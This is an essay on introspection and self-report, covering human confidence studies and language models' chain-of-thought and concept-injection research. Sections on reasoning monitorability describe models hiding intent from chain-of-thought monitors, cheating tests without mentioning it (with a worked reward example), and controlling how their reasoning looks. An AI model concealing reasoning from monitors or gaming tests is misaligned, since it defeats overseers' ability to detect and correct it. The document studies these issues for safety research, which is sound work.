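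A good fit also does not settle the causal question. As with the two imaginary machines, an earlier brain signal that fed both the choice and the rating could produce the same data as the hierarchical design.

Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) compared 14 models on three large datasets in which people rated their confidence. The model that did best overall includes noise that affects only confidence, and it lets confidence depend on how visible the stimulus was as well as on the evidence for the choice. If this model is right, a confidence rating depends partly on the evidence behind the choice and partly on the stimulus by another path. They also found that some of the models were hard to tell apart using this kind of data.

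### Inferring one's own performance

In Fleming and Daw's second-order model (2017), a person judges her own choice in much the same way as she would judge someone else's. When she rates her confidence she has y, but not the signal x behind her choice. She also knows which answer a she gave, and roughly how reliable she is. Her confidence is the probability that her answer matches the stimulus:

confidence = P(d = a | y, a).

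The answer therefore counts as evidence. Suppose the two signals have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, as in the dual-channel example. If y is zero, it favours neither answer. The person knows she is right 84% of the time, so after answering "left" she is 84% confident that the diamond was on the left. If y is −1, which favours "right", her confidence in "left" falls to about 42%, and she concludes that she has probably made a mistake.

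In the general model, the two signals are correlated, either because x helps to produce y, as in the hierarchical design, or because both have a common source. Fleming and Daw's equations apply in both cases, so the model can fit people's ratings well without showing which is true.

A report can be an inference and still depend on the state. Nisbett and Wilson's readers apparently inferred the causes of their ratings from general beliefs alone. In Fleming and Daw's model, the inference also uses a signal that carries information about the evidence behind the choice. *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space* applies a similar idea to reports of seeing something. It suggests that the brain makes separate inferences about whether anything was perceived and what was perceived, so that being unaware of a circle is much like being unaware of a square.

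Charles, King and Dehaene (2014) tested a different explanation of how people notice mistakes. In their dual-route account, a fast unconscious route leads from the stimulus to the hand, while a slower conscious route works out which response the task requires. The person notices a mistake when the two disagree. In their experiment, people made quick judgments about the size of digits so hard to see that about half went unseen. The researchers could tell from brain recordings which hand a person had used even when she had not seen the digit, but they could tell which hand she should have used, and whether she had made a mistake, only when she had seen it.

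In this account, the digit is a common source of the movement and of the standard by which the brain judges it. But the brain must also register the movement to compare it with the standard. So the report of a mistake depends on both the common source and the movement itself.

### Changing the monitor

Researchers can intervene by stimulating the brain. *Stimulation in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Changes Subjective Evaluation of Percepts* notes that many researchers expect to find a monitor in the prefrontal cortex, because damage there can cause a mismatch between people's subjective reports and their performance. In 2010, Rounis and colleagues applied rapid magnetic pulses to both sides of the prefrontal cortex in 20 people to suppress activity there for some minutes. The participants then judged whether a diamond was on the left or the right and rated how clearly they had seen it.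 The researchers adjusted the contrast to keep accuracy near 75%. After the stimulation, people's ratings distinguished less well between correct answers and mistakes. A sham treatment did not have this effect.

Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, twice failed to reproduce the result. They used a score that measures how well people's ratings separate right from wrong answers, relative to how well they do the task. In the original study, prefrontal stimulation had lowered this score by about 0.35. In their first experiment, it rose by 0.06 relative to a control group that received pulses to the top of the head. In their second, it rose by an average of 0.07 in 17 people. Of the seven whose scores changed substantially, three got worse and four got better.

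The two teams disagree about which data to use. The score becomes unstable if a person gives nearly the same rating every time, so Bor and colleagues excluded anyone with such extreme results. Only 7 of Rounis's 20 participants would have qualified under that rule. When Bor's team included the people they had excluded from their own first experiment, they did find a significant difference (p = 0.037), but mainly because the control group had improved. Some of the original researchers criticized the replication in 2018. In *Response to Ruby et al*, Bor, Barrett and colleagues (2018) replied that the criticisms were misplaced.

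The exclusions left only 12 people in each of the two main groups. Even when Bor's team combined their two experiments, the data were only about three times as likely if the stimulation had no effect as if it had the effect they were looking for. The original finding is therefore doubtful but not refuted.

Other studies give some support that the monitor can change separately from what it monitors. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, two monkeys made a perceptual judgment, then showed their confidence by how long they would wait for a reward. Magnetic pulses to the prefrontal cortex during the judgment made their waiting times a poorer guide to whether they had been right, but did not make their judgments worse. Pulses during the wait had no such effect. One explanation is that the brain registers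 confidence during the judgment and later only reads it out.

*Brain stimulation over dorsomedial prefrontal cortex causally affects metacognitive bias* applied a weak electric current to people. The current lowered their confidence in general while their accuracy stayed level, although the statistical evidence was weak (a Bayes factor of 2.52). It did not affect how well they understood other people's minds. If a single faculty interprets both our own minds and other people's, as Carruthers holds, one might expect the current to affect both confidence and the understanding of others. But the current may only have made people more reluctant to say they were confident, which need not involve that faculty.

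If results like these hold up, they show that something can change the report without changing the choice. In the formulas above, the stimulation would disturb y and leave x unchanged. Both the dual-channel and the hierarchical designs allow this, so the results would not show that the state causes the monitor's verdict.

Results like Rounis's don't prove that there is a separate monitor. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* describes an artificial neural network that gives both answers and confidence ratings. Adding random noise to its next-to-last layer impaired the confidence ratings more than the answers, as in Rounis's result. The researchers add that standard signal detection models can also explain the result.

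### Changing the state

To test whether confidence depends on the evidence behind a choice, researchers would have to change that evidence without changing the stimulus. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* discusses a study that applied weak magnetic pulses to the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the brain's surface. People became less accurate but more confident.

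The single-channel design can produce this result, even though it looks like a failure of monitoring. Suppose a person says she is confident whenever x is above 2 or below −2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, she is right 84% of the time and confident 16% of the time. Raising the standard deviation to 1.5 lowers her accuracy to 75% but makes her confident 28% of the time, because noise produces more extreme signals. Her ratings still follow the strength of the signal, but that strength is now a less reliable indicator of whether she is right. But the experiment cannot distinguish between the three designs, because the visual cortex feeds both the choice and the rating in all of them.

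Pulses to the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, act at a later stage. In *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence*, people judged a visual stimulus and received single pulses to one side of this area. A pulse to the side that prepared the chosen response raised confidence and a pulse to the other side lowered it, but accuracy did not change. The effect was similar whether the pulse came before the judgment or just after it. It was clearest after correct answers, and there was some evidence of the opposite pattern after mistakes.

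The direction of the effect depended on the response, so general distraction is an unlikely explanation. The result suggests that confidence depends partly on how the brain prepares the response, and not only on the stimulus through a separate path. It also fits Fleming and Daw's claim that people use their own actions as evidence. But preparing a response is different from having evidence for it. The participants may have inferred how sure they were from how readily the response came, as they might infer that someone else was sure if she answered without hesitating.

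## Reports given during thinking and reports given afterwards

In most of these experiments, people reported on a choice after making it. By then they may have forgotten how they chose, or may be working it out from the choice itself. Reporting while they are still choosing leaves less time for either to happen, but it may change how they think.

### Thinking aloud and explaining oneself

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon set out the standard theory in "Verbal Reports as Data" (1980). A person gives a concurrent report when she says her thoughts aloud as they occur, and a retrospective report when she recalls them after the task. They argued that people can report the thoughts they are attending to because these thoughts are in short-term memory. People can still retrieve most of them easily after a task of a few seconds, but after a longer task they forget more and may fill the gaps by inference.

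On this theory, the effect of a concurrent report depends on what the experimenter asks for. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 in her head may already be saying "four sixes are twenty-four" silently, so saying it aloud changes little. Someone picturing a chessboard has to find words for the picture, which slows her down but should not change the order of her thoughts. Someone who has to explain why she takes each step needs thoughts she would not otherwise have had, and these can change the result.

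Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) conducted a meta-analysis of 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke while working with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on how well people did (r = −0.03). People who had to describe or explain their thinking did better than those who worked in silence. Both thinking aloud and explaining tended to slow the work.

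Explaining oneself can therefore be useful, but it is a poor guide to how a person thinks when she isn't explaining. The result for thinking aloud is more reassuring, but it concerns only performance, and people can reach the same answer in different ways. It is also an average over many tasks. In 1993, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks found that speaking while working made people worse at insight problems, whose solutions tend to come suddenly.

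Explaining a preference can also affect a later choice. Schooler's *Bridging the Objective/Subjective Divide* describes an experiment by Timothy Wilson and colleagues in which people chose a poster to take home. Some first analysed why they felt as they did about the posters. Several weeks later, these people were less satisfied with their choice than the others and less likely to have hung the poster up. Schooler suggests that in looking for reasons, they formed a mistaken picture of their feelings and lost touch with them.

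### Noticing that one's mind has wandered

Researchers who study mind wandering compare reports that people volunteer with reports they give when asked. In the method Schooler describes, people read a text and signal whenever they notice that their mind has wandered. The experimenter also interrupts occasionally to ask whether their mind was wandering just then. If a reader says yes but had not signalled, her mind had wandered without her noticing.

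Sayette, Reichle and Schooler used this method in 2009 with 54 men, who drank either alcohol or a placebo before reading. Those who drank alcohol were more likely to say, when asked, that their minds had been wandering. After adjusting for this increase, the researchers found that these men were also less likely to catch themselves mind-wandering. The alcohol seems to have made their minds wander more often and made them less likely to notice it.

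This is difficult to explain if mind wandering always includes awareness that one's mind is wandering. But Giustina and Kriegel could say that the reader was aware of each stray thought and only failed to classify her thinking as mind wandering.

There is evidence that people are usually right when asked whether they are reading mindlessly. In one study, a device tracked people's eyes as they read all of *Sense and Sensibility*. Before they reported mindless reading, their eyes rested longer on each word, and the time spent on a word depended less on how common it was. The reports therefore track a real difference in how people were reading. A reader might still infer that her mind was elsewhere from being unable to remember the last sentence. Whether or not she infers it, the question may have caused her to register the lapse as well as report it.

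### Self-descriptions that come true

A report can also change the state it describes. Kircanski, Lieberman and Craske (2012) had 88 people who were afraid of spiders approach a live one. One group put their fear into words as they approached. A week later, this group did not report less fear than the other groups, but their skin showed a weaker stress response to a new spider, so naming the fear may have weakened the bodily reaction.

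The philosopher Victoria McGeer thinks that a similar effect explains much of the authority people have about their own minds. She argues that when people describe their attitudes and intentions, they commit themselves to living up to the description. Suppose Anna says that she won't hold the interruptions against her colleague. Her friends will now expect her to be civil to him, and she has a reason to be. She can make her statement true by how she behaves, while an observer can only predict whether she will.

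This is a form of self-shaping, like forming the image of a pink elephant while reporting it, but it takes longer and can fail. It applies to only some states, since Anna can't get rid of a headache by living up to the statement that she doesn't have one. Where it applies, the truth of a report is weak evidence that the speaker detected anything, because Anna, for example, may have had no settled attitude towards her colleague before she spoke.

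### Written reasoning in language models

Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train them to do this by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score called the reward, and training strengthens whatever led to the higher scores. A chain of thought looks like someone thinking aloud, but the model also uses it to compute. In a standard model, a calculation with too many steps for one pass through the layers has to continue through the written tokens. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that prompting a model to think out loud improves its abilities and moves more of the relevant computation into language.

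When a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, the report is part of the thinking, which is close to containment. But a model can also settle on an answer first and then write an argument for it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues call the first case computation and the second rationalization. They found that when a task was too hard to do without written reasoning, models needed substantial help to hide what they were doing from a monitor that read their reasoning.

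### Answers decoded before the reasoning ends

If a classifier can predict the answer from a model's activations long before the model states it, the rest of the reasoning may contribute little. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Theater* with two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained classifiers to predict the final answer from activations during the reasoning. They also cut the reasoning short to make the model answer immediately, and asked another language model to predict the answer from the reasoning text alone.

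On general-knowledge questions, the classifier could read the answer from the activations much earlier than it appeared in the text. Stopping the reasoning once the classifier was confident cut the number of tokens by up to 80%, with similar accuracy. On harder science questions the reduction was at most 30%, which suggests that the model needed more of its reasoning. Passages where the model changed its mind appeared almost only in responses where the classifier's prediction also shifted a lot. So the model does not seem to be faking its changes of mind, even though it often keeps writing after it has an answer.

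Even when researchers can predict an answer from early activations, the answer may still change, and the activations may not influence it. Researchers have to change the activations to test whether they do.

In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used classifiers to predict the final answers of models trained to follow instructions. The classifiers used the activations at the last token before the reasoning began, and they predicted well on most tasks, with a typical score of 0.9 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When the researchers pushed the activations towards the other answer, the model's answer flipped in more than half of the cases.

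Changing the models' activations led them to wrong answers in two ways. Sometimes they wrote correct premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow, so the answer cannot have come from the written argument. At other times they invented false premises that supported the new answer. In those cases, the changed activations may have affected the answer directly, with the premises as a side effect, or they may have produced the premises, which then led to the answer.

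### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Another test is to add something that could influence the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favours answer D. If the model switches to D when the hint is present, the hint probably influenced it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

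How often a model describes a hint's influence depends heavily on the hint and the model. Using hints such as a professor's opinion, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without training in reasoning. This suggests that such training can make written reasoning more informative, though still incomplete.

These omissions resemble those of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who did not mention the position of the stockings. But copying a hint takes so little computation that a model can do it in a single pass through its layers, without needing to write about the hint. The low rates therefore show that a chain of thought can omit a simple influence, but they are weaker evidence that it can omit a plan that takes many steps to work out.

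### Editing the reasoning

The most direct way to learn whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is to edit the reasoning and let the model continue. Suppose a model multiplying 17 by 24 writes that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, and a researcher changes the 68 to 78. If the model answers 418, it used the written number. If it answers 408, it may have computed the product separately, or it may have detected the error and corrected it without writing the correction.

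Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested several such edits in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes, rewording it or replacing it with meaningless filler. On three sets of fairly easy questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, while on a set of algebra problems it did so more than 60% of the time. On most tasks, the larger and more capable models depended less on their written reasoning. These models are now old, but the method applies to any model whose reasoning researchers can edit.

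Editing the written reasoning shows whether the answer depends on it, and changing an earlier activation shows whether that activation influences the answer. A model can show both effects, because an early inclination towards one answer may steer the reasoning while the answer still depends partly on that reasoning.

Reasoning can be incomplete even when the answer depends on it. In the multiplication example, the written numbers might determine the answer even though an unmentioned hint made the model choose that method. Editing the numbers would show that they mattered, but it would not reveal the hint.

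### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI uses chains of thought to look for misbehaviour. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines a model's monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called preserving the monitorability of written reasoning a "core goal", but added that it also needs ways to audit models without relying on that reasoning.

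In the main tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra performed a task and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The score, which comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags every case scores zero.

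On average across the tests, monitors that read only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol for most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing, and the gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer passages. It remained in two of the tests, where an intervention such as a hint shifted Astra's answers but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent argument for them.

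Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol. In two tests, this was because Astra acknowledged the hint more often in its final answers. So a report given afterwards can sometimes reveal an influence better than one given during the process, although monitors that could read the reasoning still did much better overall than those that could not.

Astra can also do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. When a model can do more of a task in its activations alone, less of the work has to appear in its written reasoning.

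Astra also has more control over what its reasoning looks like. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In passages of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one example, researchers asked Astra a factual question and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. The question required only recall, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text.

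Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs some layers repeatedly before producing a token, allowing more computation between words. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. But in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that some changes to architecture improve what models can do without written reasoning. They also found that reinforcement learning can increase models' control over their written reasoning, and they expect more capable models to be harder to monitor.

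### How rewarding a report can loosen its tie to the state

Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks honest does not necessarily make its reasoning honest. OpenAI penalized models for writing about cheating, and *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that the penalty did not stop most of the misbehaviour and that the models learned to hide their intent.

Suppose a model earns 1 point when its program passes a test and loses 0.6 points if its reasoning mentions cheating. Honest work passes half the time, and cheating always passes.

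| What the model does | Average points for passing | Penalty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cheats and writes that it is cheating | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Cheats without writing it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The penalty makes honest work more rewarding than open cheating, so the model may cheat less at first. But cheating without mentioning it in the reasoning earns the highest reward, and once the model does this by chance, training will reinforce it. Eventually the reasoning doesn't mention cheating, whether or not the model cheats. This happens because the reward depends on the wording of the reasoning, and the model loses less reward by changing the wording than by giving up cheating.

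The usual precaution is to hide the reasoning from the grader, the program that scores each attempt. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, sets out initial guidelines for training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend that automated graders should not be able to see the reasoning. OpenAI has not always done this. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that graders saw the reasoning in some of the training of recent OpenAI models, but mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis that this probably did little harm. For Astra, OpenAI says only that it is "fairly confident" there was no significant pressure of this kind.

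Hiding the reasoning during training doesn't remove all the pressure on it, because the same network writes the reasoning and the answer. If the network learns to keep certain things out of its answers, it may keep them out of its reasoning too. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) found this effect in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*.

Some rewards may strengthen the connection instead. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded reasoning for how much it revealed about the model's output, without using a monitor or labelled examples. They tested this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them because of training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. The training also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

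This reward avoids the incentive to sound innocent, but it measures how well the reasoning predicts the output, not whether it reveals what caused the output. If a hint leads a model to answer D and the model argues convincingly for D on other grounds, its reasoning predicts the answer without revealing the hint.

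## Language models reporting on states planted in them

Unlike experimenters who work with people, researchers can plant a chosen state in a language model by adding a pattern to its activations, without changing the text. They then know what the target state is and where it begins, so they can check whether the report follows it.

### How concept injection works

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, where he tested nine Claude models. To find the pattern for a concept such as bread, he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and recorded one layer's activation just before the model's answer. He did the same for other words and subtracted their average:

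concept vector = activation for "bread" − average activation for other words

The subtraction removes what all such prompts have in common and leaves a list of numbers specific to bread. Lindsey then added this list to the activations at the same layer during a different conversation:

new activation = old activation + strength × concept vector

He injected the concept at every token from just before the question to the end of the answer. The injection worked best about two thirds of the way up the layers, at a strength of 2 or 4. The model usually didn't report weaker injections, and much stronger ones made it write only about the concept or produce nonsense.

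The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A second language model scored the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent and reported an injected thought before naming the right concept. The order matters because a model that has already written "bread" can infer the injection from its own words. In one failed trial, the model first denied detecting anything, then wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, where it made no sense, and changed its answer.

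### Four criteria for an introspective report

Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description of the state is correct.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state.
- Internality: the influence of the state does not pass through text that the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it is in the state, instead of only turning the state into words.

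The last criterion, that the model registers the state it reports, is the hardest to test. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it can begin with "I am thinking about", as it would without the push, and the push then supplies "love". The report is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model could have produced it without registering anything. Asking whether there is an injected thought is a better test, because a push towards "love" does not directly make the answer "yes" more likely. Lindsey treats success on this question as indirect evidence, since he did not look for the registration itself.

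### How often the models succeeded

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, now more than a year old, did best. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 met the scoring rules in about 20% of trials, and it never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. If its true false-alarm rate had been 5%, it would have had about a 0.6% chance of giving no false alarms in those 100 trials. So although the model usually missed an injection, its positive answers were informative.

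Some misses show that a state can influence a model's words without the model reporting it. After an injection of "ocean", Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

Lindsey also tested some simpler explanations. A concept vector might make the model more likely to answer yes to any question, but injections did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model might also claim a detection so that it could write about bread. When Lindsey told it that it could write about any concept if it detected nothing, the model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. Random vectors had to be much larger than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then the model reported only 9 in 100.

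The answers often included details that nobody can check, such as how strong or unnatural the thought seemed. Lindsey considers only the claims that the model detected and named the concept to be supported, and he draws no conclusion about experience.

### A word the model did not choose

In another experiment, Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked which word it brought to mind, and filled in the model's answer himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to give that word, it usually said the word was an accident.

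Lindsey then injected the vector for bread into the activations for the earlier sentence. The model more often reported that it had meant to write "bread" and made up a reason. A vector for an unrelated word was less effective, and injecting the bread vector only after the answer was in place did not have a similar effect.

The model could have judged the word by rereading the sentence and working out what it would have answered. The effect of the injection suggests that it also drew on activations from before the answer, which normally carry information about what it was going to write. Unlike most people in the choice blindness experiment, the model usually disowned the substituted word, but it was more likely to defend the word when Lindsey had also altered those activations.

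This effect was strongest slightly more than halfway through the model's layers and was absent at the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts. The two abilities therefore probably depend on different mechanisms, and success at one is weak evidence for the other.

### Asking after the injection has stopped

In Lindsey's main experiment, the vector is still present while the model answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) instead stopped the injection before asking about it. They injected a concept into layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, while it processed an opening message and a fixed reply. The words were the same with and without an injection, so when the question came, the two cases differed only in the stored activations from that opening exchange.

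The researchers measured the probability that the model's next word would be "yes". With a plain description of the experiment, an injection raised it from 0.2% to 0.3%. They then added a document that explained how a model could draw on its earlier states and summarized Lindsey's results. With the document, an injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

A correct answer here depends on a trace of an earlier event, as Mill and James thought reports of one's own thinking do. But the trace is still present when the model answers. The experiment shows that a model can report an intervention that has ended, but not one whose effects have disappeared.

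The researchers also translated the activations of each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" began to rise around layer 48, came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62, and then lost most of that gain in the last two or three layers. If these readings reflect what the model uses, it can register an injection and still deny it. The researchers did not test this by changing these layers.

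They also tested whether the model carried information about which of nine concepts they had injected. It had to answer with a number from a freshly shuffled list, so a push towards the word "music" alone would not have produced the right number. Perfect answers would carry log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits of information about the concept. Under the best of 24 prompts, the probabilities at layer 62 carried 1.66 bits. "Programming" was almost always identified correctly, but "cats" and "bread" never were.

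The results depended heavily on the prompt. Accuracy was 68% to 84% when the prompt asked whether some concept seemed especially salient, and at most 70% when it accurately described the injection (chance was 50%). In Llama-3.3-70B, the document that had helped Qwen lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%, mainly because the model then answered yes in 97% of the trials without an injection. A low detection rate under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability, and a high rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

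### From the injection to the answer

Two studies in 2026 traced how an injection leads to a report by changing components along the way. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, and injected 500 concepts at layer 37. They used a separately trained approximation of the model to break its activity down into features, which are patterns that tend to respond to one kind of text or situation. They describe a path with three steps:

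1. Just above the injection, a very large number of features respond, each to certain kinds of disturbance. The researchers call them evidence carriers. Some are specific to a topic, such as geology when the concept is granite.
2. The evidence carriers suppress a second group, the gates, in layers 45 to 61. Without an injection, the gates are active and push the model towards "no".
3. Once the gates are suppressed, the model can answer "yes".

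To test this, the researchers reset the 200 leading gates to the values they have without an injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead gave the gates the values they have with an injection, in runs without one, the model reported an injected thought in up to 25.1% of trials. No small group of evidence carriers had much effect, but removing all the carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate.

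Resetting the gates impaired the model's ability to name the concept less than its ability to detect the injection. When the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, including the claim to detect a thought, the model named the right concept 57.7% of the time with the gates suppressed and 46.2% with them reset. Detecting an injection and naming the concept thus seem to depend on largely different parts of the model.

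Macar and colleagues also found that this ability arises late in training. A version of Gemma trained only to predict text reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo, first distinguished the two cases when training began to use pairs of better and worse answers. Later training can also hide the ability. When the researchers removed the activation pattern that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection of fairly weak injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

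*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* avoids both the approximation and the need to interpret free-form answers. The researchers showed three models a numbered list of ten words and injected a concept at one word or at none. Each model had to answer with the word's number or "none", and only the first token of its answer counted. With concepts that had worked especially well in earlier trials, the models named the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions.

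They then looked for the responsible attention heads, the units that carry out attention within each layer. In each model they found 32 "gate heads", 3% to 4% of the total, that affect whether the model names any position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer that affect which position it names. In the smallest model, which has 36 layers numbered from 0, the injection was at layer 3, the gate heads were in layers 19 to 23 or just below, and the router heads were in layer 24.

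The next table shows the percentage of trials in which each model named a position, right or wrong. Resetting a head means replacing its output with the output it has without an injection.

| Model | No injection | Injection | Injection, gate heads reset | Injection, router heads reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.6 | 62.3 | 18.5 | 50.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 37.2 | 74.7 | 39.3 | 68.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12.2 | 76.2 | 19.3 | 61.8 |

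Resetting the gate heads brought the report rate most of the way back to the false-alarm rate. Giving these heads their outputs from a run with an injection, during a run without one, raised the report rate to between 42% and 69%. In another test, the gate heads received outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads from an injection at another. The reported position matched the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%.

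Macar and colleagues had found that no single attention head was critical. The difference probably comes from the tasks. In the list task, the vector is present only at one earlier word, so attention has to carry the information to the answer. In Lindsey's task, which Macar and colleagues used, the vector is also present where the answer begins.

These experiments are good evidence that the reports depend causally on the injection. They also show more about the order of events than the model's design already guarantees, because they identify a separate step between the injection and the answer. Researchers can switch this step off while much of the information about the concept remains, and they can switch it on without an injection. A registration that contained the injected state could not occur without that state, so the causal account fits this kind of state better than containment does.

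### Whether the report comes by way of the state

According to Macar and colleagues, Morris and Plunkett regard the detection question as the strongest existing test against causal bypassing, in which an intervention affects the report without acting through the state. A vector for bread pushes a model towards the word "bread", which easily explains why the model names the concept correctly, but the vector has no obvious connection with the idea of an injection.

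Macar and colleagues describe work by Victor Godet, who found that injections made Mistral-22B more likely to answer yes when asked about injected thoughts, and similarly more likely to agree that 1 + 1 = 3. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues checked for this in Qwen and found that injections moved the answers to clear factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points. However, the answers to questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points, compared with 39.1 for the question about injections. Part of the effect on the question about injections may therefore come from the model becoming less certain.

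The task with ten positions is less open to this objection, because a general push towards "yes" cannot explain why the same vector leads to the answer "3" at one position and "7" at another. The path through the gates also makes a simple shortcut less likely, and Macar and colleagues found that no single direction in the activations could account for detection.

The intervention cannot bypass the reported state if that state is the added pattern, because adding the pattern is the intervention. But if the state is thinking about bread, as a model might while it reads a recipe, the vector could set off the report through other effects. The experiments show much more convincingly that the report depends on the added pattern than that it depends on thinking about bread.

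### Detecting a disturbance without knowing its content

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated concept injection in open models and concluded that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that a model can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. According to Macar and colleagues' description of the work, the models often detected an injection and then named the wrong concept. Lederman and Mahowald also tested whether models infer the injection from the text, since the injected vector changes a model's word predictions and may make an ordinary prompt unexpected. They found that such inference could explain some of the detections but not all, so the inferential account is right about these reports to that extent.

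Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that their model's activations carried information about which concept they had injected. Lederman and Mahowald answer that this shows only that the effects of an injection persist, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. In their own results, information about the concept was greatest under prompts where the model's yes-or-no answers detected the injection no better than chance.

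*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* gives a different reply. If the models detected any large disturbance, random vectors of the same size should also have set off reports. They did not, and the models named the right position in less than 7% of those trials. This is evidence against a completely general detector. However, the researchers had picked the concepts because the models located them well, and had not picked the random vectors this way. A detector sensitive to only some directions would produce the same result without using the meaning of the concept.

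Content-agnostic detection would still meet the grounding criterion for the claim "something has changed", but it would not support "I am thinking about bread". Like the signal from Armstrong's red lamp, it could be perfectly reliable without identifying the model's state.

### Altered activations and altered text

Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel raise a related objection. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, the three showed that models which detect injections cannot reliably distinguish them from matched changes to the input. A model that responds the same way to an injected concept and to an oddity in the prompt may be detecting oddities of any origin, without special access to its own states.

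Two experiments suggest that models keep injections and text apart to some extent. Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence. One prompt asked the model to name the word it was thinking about, and another asked it to repeat the sentence exactly. All nine models did both more often than chance, so the injection had not simply overwritten the text. But each prompt asked for only one of these tasks, and the model never had to judge where a given disturbance came from.

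In the list task, the researchers replaced one of the ten words with the concept word and injected nothing. The models named that position in only 1% to 11% of trials. This shows that an unexpected word is not enough to make the models name its position reliably, but the comparison was uneven because the injected vectors were three to six times as large as the activations they were added to, and a single odd word probably causes a much smaller disturbance.

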